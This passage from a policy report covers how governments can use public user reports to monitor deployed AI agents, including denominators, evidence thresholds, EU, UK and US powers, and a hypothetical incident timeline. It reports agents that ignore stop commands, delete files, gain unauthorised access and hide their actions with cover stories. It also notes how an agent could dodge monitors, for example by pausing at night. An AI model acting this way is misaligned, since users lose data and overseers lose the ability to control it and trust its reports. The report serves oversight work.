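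Chapman's formula can't correct for this. It can estimate how many incidents are missing from both lists by chance, but only if every incident had some chance of appearing on them. When an agent successfully deceives its user, the incident can't appear on any list that depends on the user noticing.

An AI system may also affect people other than the person using it. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. According to Parekh (2026), a commentary in *AI* that draws on press reports, the company said it couldn't notify the users concerned. Those users had no way of knowing what had happened, so they could hardly have complained about it.

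Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that many users won't report what they see, that confidentiality stops some developers from sharing transcripts, and that less technical users may not recognise a problem. They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest. The total number of incidents probably is higher, even allowing for false alarms by the scoring model. But nobody can calculate a rate from the reports without knowing how many times people used these systems.

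### What precursors and spikes can still tell a government

Supporters of the method reply that an incomplete count can still be useful. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare it with the reporting of near misses in aviation, where small failures can reveal a weakness before a plane crashes. A rise in cases where agents ignore instructions or take access they weren't given could be an early warning, even if each case does little damage. They also suggest watching for more sophisticated concealment, because doing so might give some notice before users can no longer detect it.

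This argument is reasonable if agents gradually get better at hiding things. They would then go through a period of clumsy deception that users could catch, and the Observatory has recorded many incomplete cover stories of this kind. The argument is weaker if a new model is suddenly much better at concealment than its predecessor. The aviation comparison is also limited, because safety officials know how many flights took off and can check a pilot's report against radar and flight recorders.

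Spikes are easier to use than long-term trends. Agent use and posting habits rarely change much overnight, so a sudden cluster of similar reports about one product probably has a specific cause. Suppose a product averages one incident every two days. If incidents happened independently, five or more would occur on the same day only about once in 5,800 days. A team watching 50 such products would get roughly three false alarms a year, few enough to investigate easily.

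A rise in reports might come from a popular post that encouraged other users to share old stories. Analysts can check this by asking when each event happened and which version of the product was involved. If five users lost files within hours of the same update, analysts have good reason to contact the developer that day, even if they don't know how many users were unaffected.

### The denominators that companies could supply

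A denominator is the number of times an incident could have happened. For a question about stop commands, the useful denominator is the number of stop commands that reached an agent while it was working. The total number of chatbot users is a poor choice because most of them never use an agent.

| Question | Useful denominator |
|---|---|
| Do agents ignore stop commands? | Stop commands that reached a working agent |
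| Do agents delete files without permission? | Sessions in which an agent was able to delete files |
| Do agents obtain extra access? | Sessions with access limits, grouped by how strict they were |
| Do agents try to escape from tests? | Test runs, with those designed to provoke an escape listed separately |
| Do agents hide what they have done? | Sessions that someone checked in full against the logs |

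Companies could break these figures down by month, product and version. Any that don't want competitors to learn how much business they do could report only relative figures, which are enough for a government to see a trend. For example, a company could set June's stop commands at 100 and report July's as 300. If users posted 40 cases of ignored commands in June and 60 in July, reported cases per command would have halved, even though the count had gone up by half.

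A company has an interest in making its denominator large. It could, for example, count every suggested line of code as a session, which would make almost any problem look rare. The government should therefore define the unit in advance and have an auditor check it. Even with the right denominator, public posts would give only a rate of reported incidents, which could change with users' habits.

A company could measure the actual rate by reviewing the logs of a random sample of sessions, whether or not anyone had complained. If reviewers examined 10,000 sessions and found five in which an agent ignored a stop command, the estimated rate would be 0.05%, with a range of about 0.02% to 0.12%. The company could publish this result without revealing any user's conversation. The sample would miss sessions that run entirely on a customer's own hardware, so the company should also say what share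 of use it represents.

Such a sample could also reveal deception that users had missed. In five of METR's 44 cases, an agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, while warning that companies may have missed or not reported much worse cases.

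## Turning findings into government action

Open-source findings are most useful to a government as grounds for seeking non-public data, such as a company's logs, and Bollinger and colleagues recommend using them this way. An official who receives a finding still has to choose a response and decide how certain they need to be before acting.

### How sure an official needs to be

| Response | What the official should have first | What a mistake would cost |
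|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | A plausible report that nobody has checked | A few hours of analysts' time |
| Ask the developer | Several similar reports, or one with good evidence | Some of the company's time |
| Warn the public | A full log, plus an independent report or a successful reproduction | Lost sales for the company, and less attention to the next warning |
| Demand logs | A specific suspicion that the logs could confirm or rule out, and a legal power | Legal expense, and intrusion on the users whose sessions are in the logs |
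| Restrict the service | Strong evidence of serious, continuing harm that a milder step wouldn't stop | Disruption for everyone who relies on the service |

The responses get harsher further down the table, but a harsher response doesn't always require more evidence. An official needs less certainty to demand logs than to issue a public warning, because the official can use the logs to check the suspicion.

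For a warning or a restriction, officials can estimate how sure they need to be by comparing the two possible mistakes. Acting is better than doing nothing if:

chance the fault is real × benefit of acting > chance it isn't × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a warning would save users £3 million if an agent is deleting files, and would cost £1 million if it isn't. The official should warn if the probability that it is deleting files is above 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%. Suspending the agent might save £8 million if the reports are right, but cost £6 million if they are wrong. Suspension is then better than doing nothing if the probability is above 6 ÷ (6 + 8) ≈ 43%, but better than a warning only if it is above 50%. These figures are invented, and real ones would be rough. The official must also meet any legal test.

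### What to define in advance

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the event and whether the event is within scope. Events involving help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or loss of the developer's control are then escalated directly, even if nobody has been hurt yet. For other events, the assessor considers shared causes with earlier incidents, severity, spread across borders, permanent damage and near misses. The outcome is to escalate the case, alert other governments or discard it.

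Five of the ten cases, including Grok's sexualised images, led to escalation. The case of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer led to an alert. In another case, OpenAI allegedly failed to tell the authorities about a user's violent conversations before he carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues discarded it because AI was not a cause of the attack. That may be right for international coordination, but a national regulator would still want to know what OpenAI's staff had seen, so a government that borrows these criteria shouldn't ignore discarded cases.

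The severity scale also proved hard to apply. A case normally has to reach Level 4 or 5 to be escalated. The Grok images and a pattern of psychological harm among chatbot users each scored 3 in several categories of harm but didn't reach 4 in any. Gomez and colleagues escalated both after grouping the individual events, although they acknowledge that the scale has no rule for adding up harm across categories. Another team could follow the same steps and reach a different result.

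They trace many such failures to missing data. A developer may see its model give dangerous help but never learn what the user did next, while a hospital or police force may see the harm but not the conversation. No single company can see patterns that span several. One of the better arguments for open-source work is that some evidence isn't in any AI company's records. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns among the ten cases, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even complete data from every developer would not have revealed them.

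They also criticise current laws for applying only after harm has occurred, assessing incidents one at a time, using terms that developers can't measure, and treating continuing problems as single events. The EU's rules for financial firms avoid some of these faults by requiring firms to group technical failures that share a cause and by setting measurable thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients and disruption lasting more than 24 hours.

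Continuing problems need a different trigger. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts. If that number alone triggered an emergency response, the response would be permanent. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal range and responding when the rate moves outside it, as banks do with fraud losses. This requires regular figures based on agreed definitions, but so far companies have published figures only occasionally.

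A department that monitors coding agents can decide much of its response to findings in advance. It should write down what counts as one event, how many similar events in a day will trigger a call to the developer, and who may approve a public warning on a weekend. It also needs a working phone number for each major developer.

### Powers and entry points in the EU

Only the AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes three ways for outsiders to give the Office evidence, and the Act provides a fourth, through a panel of experts.

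| Route | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| General complaints tool | People and organisations, under their own names | AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the model |
| Downstream complaint | Firms that build products on another company's model, under their own names | Breaches of the rules for general-purpose models |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider, anonymously if they wish | Harmful practices and other violations |
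| Scientific panel alert | The panel's independent experts | Risks from general-purpose models at EU level |

A think tank with evidence that a coding agent ignores its users could use the general tool if the same company made the agent and the model. If the agent runs on another company's model, the complaint will usually go to a national authority instead. Evidence about the model itself is harder to submit, because the general tool excludes breaches of the model rules and the think tank isn't a downstream firm. The think tank could try to interest the scientific panel in that evidence.

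The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, an alert must set out the facts and reasons, and may include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative. The panel can therefore formally submit open-source evidence to the AI Office, though it does not have to consider what a think tank sends.

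An alert needs a majority, or 31 votes if the panel is full. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets a third of the members request that the Commission demand information from a provider, although the AI Office may refuse. Twenty members could therefore seek a company's records before the panel decides whether to issue an alert. If three members ask, the chair can also have the secretariat arrange a hearing with outside parties, where analysts could present their evidence.

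The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but if it does, it can demand documents and other information it needs to check whether a provider is complying with the Act. *Article 91* requires each demand to state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for misleading answers. The Commission can also test a model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request the model's weights and the same access as the provider's employees, and have the provider switch off logging that would track the testers.

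If the evidence is serious enough, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to take safety measures or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Screenshots alone are unlikely to meet that test, but they could justify demanding records that do.

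### Powers in the UK and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute can test models and ask questions, but it can't compel a company to answer or suspend a product. Other regulators have stronger powers over narrower subjects. Ofcom can demand information from services that the Online Safety Act covers, and the Information Commissioner's Office can do so when personal data is involved. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies that mislead consumers, so it could act against a developer that falsely advertised an agent as always obeying a stop command. None of them can demand an agent's logs simply because the agent escaped its user's control.

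Stein and colleagues point to a possible model for filling part of this gap. The UK's Office for National Statistics can require businesses to answer surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017. A similar power over AI developers could give officials the usage figures they need to turn incident counts into rates, though it would be too slow for an emergency.

In the United States, Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord committing them to four layers of controls and audits. Federal computer-crime law is a poor substitute for a reporting duty, because prosecutors must prove that someone intended the unauthorised access. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to supply information, and used this power in September 2025 to question seven firms about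 companion chatbots.

Members of the public can report incidents to the agencies that administer the state AI laws, but state attorneys general are often a better place to send well-checked evidence because they can demand documents under consumer law. New York's new office, DIGIT, will monitor incidents and enforce the state's AI law. Matias and Zhang warn that it will receive unreliable information until someone sets standards for incident reports and the investigations that follow.

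### What governments have done so far

In the best-known cases involving AI agents, regulators have acted mainly on what companies disclosed. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. The requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

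Outside evidence has had more influence in cases about images. Attorneys general in California and other states quoted researchers' counts when they demanded action from xAI. The Dutch data-protection authority ran its own tests of chatbots as voting advisers and then warned the public.

Governments have taken little comparable action on the behaviour of deployed agents. The UK funds the Loss of Control Observatory, but there is no public sign that a British department has warned users or formally questioned a developer because of an incident the observatory found. Officials may have raised cases privately, but outsiders would have no way to know.

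### When failures appear overnight

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, built on its own model, in Britain and the EU. It releases an update to the agent at 21:00 on a Tuesday. A UK-funded think tank normally finds one incident involving this agent every two days.

| Time | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 07:00 | Think tank | Its software flags 11 overnight posts about deleted files |
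| 07:20 | Duty analyst | Saves the posts, merges duplicates and finds eight separate events, all after the update |
| 08:00 | Second analyst | Looks for a viral post that might have prompted the complaints, and finds none |
| 08:30 | Team leader | Calls the developer, sends the cases without usernames, and tells the AI Security Institute |
| 10:30 | The Institute | Tests both versions on dummy files; the new one deletes files after a stop command in 7 of 20 sessions, the old one in none |
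| 11:00 | A user | Sends a full log in which the stop command arrives before the deletion |
| 11:30 | The Institute | Sends the developer a draft warning and allows 90 minutes for corrections |
| 13:00 | The Institute | Tells users to back up their files and avoid the update |
| 14:00 | Developer | Withdraws the update |
| Thursday | Think tank and AI Office | The think tank files a complaint; the office asks for error reports and the number of stop commands since the update |
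| Following weeks | AI Office and think tank | The office compares the company's figures with the public evidence; the think tank corrects its count |

The 08:30 call matters most, because the developer can withdraw the update faster than any government could force it to. At that point the team has strong grounds for suspicion but can't rule out a faulty display or commands that arrived too late. By 11:00 it has a log and has reproduced the problem. If the updated agent were no worse than the old one, a gap as large as 7 to 0 would occur in fewer than one in 100 such tests. The Institute can reasonably wait for this evidence before issuing a warning, unless the new reports suggest that people are losing files quickly.

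If the company refused to withdraw the update, Britain would have no obvious power to force it to do so. The AI Office could consider interim measures, but lost files on programmers' laptops probably wouldn't meet the test of serious damage. A report that the agent had deleted a hospital's medication records would change the assessment. Someone should call the hospital immediately, without waiting for the developer's reply.

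The company might also discover that all eight users had installed the same faulty extension, and that the Institute's test machine had it too. The Institute would then have blamed the wrong product. It should correct the warning on the same page and send the correction to everyone who received the original.

### Who should do the work

| Home | Powers | Independence | Public trust | Continuity |
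|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | Can test and ask, but not compel | Depends on ministers and on companies' goodwill | Good on technical questions | Depends on political support |
| Regulator | Can demand records and impose penalties within its remit | Protected by law, though companies may lobby it | Helped by published duties and rights of appeal | Strong |
| Intelligence agency | Can collect widely, but has little authority over products | Works for the government | Weak, because it can explain so little | Strong |
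| Funded think tank | None | Can criticise ministers, but needs their grant | Good if outsiders can check its work | Weak |
| Federated international body | None | Not tied to one country, but dependent on donors | Could be good if membership is broad | Unproven |

An intelligence agency is the worst choice for routine monitoring. It would find little that anyone with a browser couldn't, and users might stop posting about their chatbots if they thought it was collecting their posts. It could help when a hostile state may be behind an incident.

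No single institution can do everything well, so a government should probably divide the work. A think tank or university could collect and publish the evidence, a safety institute could reproduce the faults, and a regulator could demand logs. The regulator should have to answer each referral within a fixed period, such as ten working days, and give reasons if it takes no action. Otherwise the think tank or university could publish good findings for years without effect.

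Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body that would monitor AI systems but not regulate them or respond to emergencies. Governments, safety institutes, universities, charities and individual analysts would contribute to it. They estimate that it would need about $50 million for its first two to three years, mostly from philanthropic foundations. They want limits on how much any one donor or region can give, and they warn against taking AI companies' money through an intermediary. They acknowledge that donors aren't accountable to voters, that most current funding for AI safety comes from the United States and Britain, and that the body's data would attract spies.

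One model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supplements its inspections with open-source information. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly described secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The agency questioned Iran about them, and its inspectors visited Natanz the following February. The claim was useful because the agency could compare it with Iran's official declarations and use a treaty to press for access.

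The proposed AI body would have an open-source unit like the agency's but no such treaty, so companies wouldn't have to declare their systems to it or admit its inspectors. If it found a discrepancy, it could publish it and refer it to a regulator such as the AI Office, which can demand access. Countries without such a regulator would gain much less.

The Conflict Observatory shows how fragile this work can be when it depends on one government. The US State Department launched it in 2022 to document possible war crimes in Ukraine using satellite images and other open sources. Its partners included a Yale University laboratory that traced Ukrainian children whom Russia had taken to camps and other facilities. In early 2025 the Trump administration ended the funding. Members of Congress feared the laboratory's evidence had been lost, which the State Department denied. The laboratory received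 a short extension to transfer its data to Europol, the EU's police agency, and continued its research with donations.

A ministry that funds AI monitoring should therefore commit several years of funding in advance and agree to give long notice of any cut. A second institution should hold a secure copy of the evidence from the start. This matters even more for AI than for war crimes, because nobody can go back to last year's version of a chatbot to collect the evidence again.

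### Objections to acting on public evidence

Publicity gives people a reason to invent incidents. A rival firm might want to damage a product's reputation, and a start-up might want its own agent to seem alarmingly capable. Practitioners told Bollinger and colleagues that dramatic stories about AI can serve companies' commercial interests. A government can limit the harm from false reports by requiring evidence from someone other than the poster before it does more than ask questions. Hoaxes could still inflate the monthly count, which is another reason to keep auditing random samples.

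Published methods could also help developers or AI systems avoid detection. Bollinger and colleagues propose publishing the general framework and sharing detailed signatures only with trusted practitioners. The need for secrecy depends on the method. An agent can easily learn to pause at night if it knows analysts look for continuous activity. It gains much less from knowing the Observatory's search terms, because users write the posts. To avoid detection, it would have to deceive those users, which the Observatory's method can't detect anyway. Search terms and scoring rules should therefore stay public, and an independent auditor should see whatever remains secret.

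Users may stop posting if they know that officials are reading. Nobody has measured how much this would reduce complaints about AI. A monitoring team could estimate the effect by comparing the number of complaints about AI products with the number about an unrelated product, such as printers, before and after it announces the project, although other events could affect either number. The team should promise not to use posts against the people who wrote them, publish the number of times officials ask for a user's identity, and offer a private form for people who would rather not post.

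The most serious political risk is that cheap public data will give ministers an excuse not to demand anything better. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts, who noted that incidents still come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. It cautions that reporting rules without enforcement merely document incidents faster. An observatory could have the same weakness if ministers cite its reports as evidence of sufficient oversight. To reduce this risk, each report should list the company data that would have answered its main question, whether anyone asked for it and what the company replied. If companies repeatedly refuse the same request, parliament has a specific case for a legal power to obtain the data.

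### Right of reply and correction of errors

A company can attract many reports because its product is popular or because its customers like posting on X, so the team should contact the company before naming its product in a finding. The team should send its evidence without users' identities, along with precise questions and a deadline. The company may correct facts and have its answer published alongside the finding, but it shouldn't be able to block publication. A few hours may be enough time to respond when users are losing data, while a company should have a couple of weeks to respond to an annual comparison of products. Once the Commission sends a provider preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond.

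Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives nuclear inspectors wider access, the International Atomic Energy Agency normally lets a state explain an inconsistency before requesting a visit. The agency can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. An AI regulator could likewise let a company explain first, unless it had reason to think the company would delete its logs.

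The monitoring team should also publish its mistakes. It can keep a dated list of corrections with the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change, and report each year how many public warnings it withdrew. If it finds that it counted one database deletion as three incidents, it should correct the total and tell the people who run any incident databases that copied the error. A team that never withdraws a warning may be very accurate, or it may be waiting too long to warn people.
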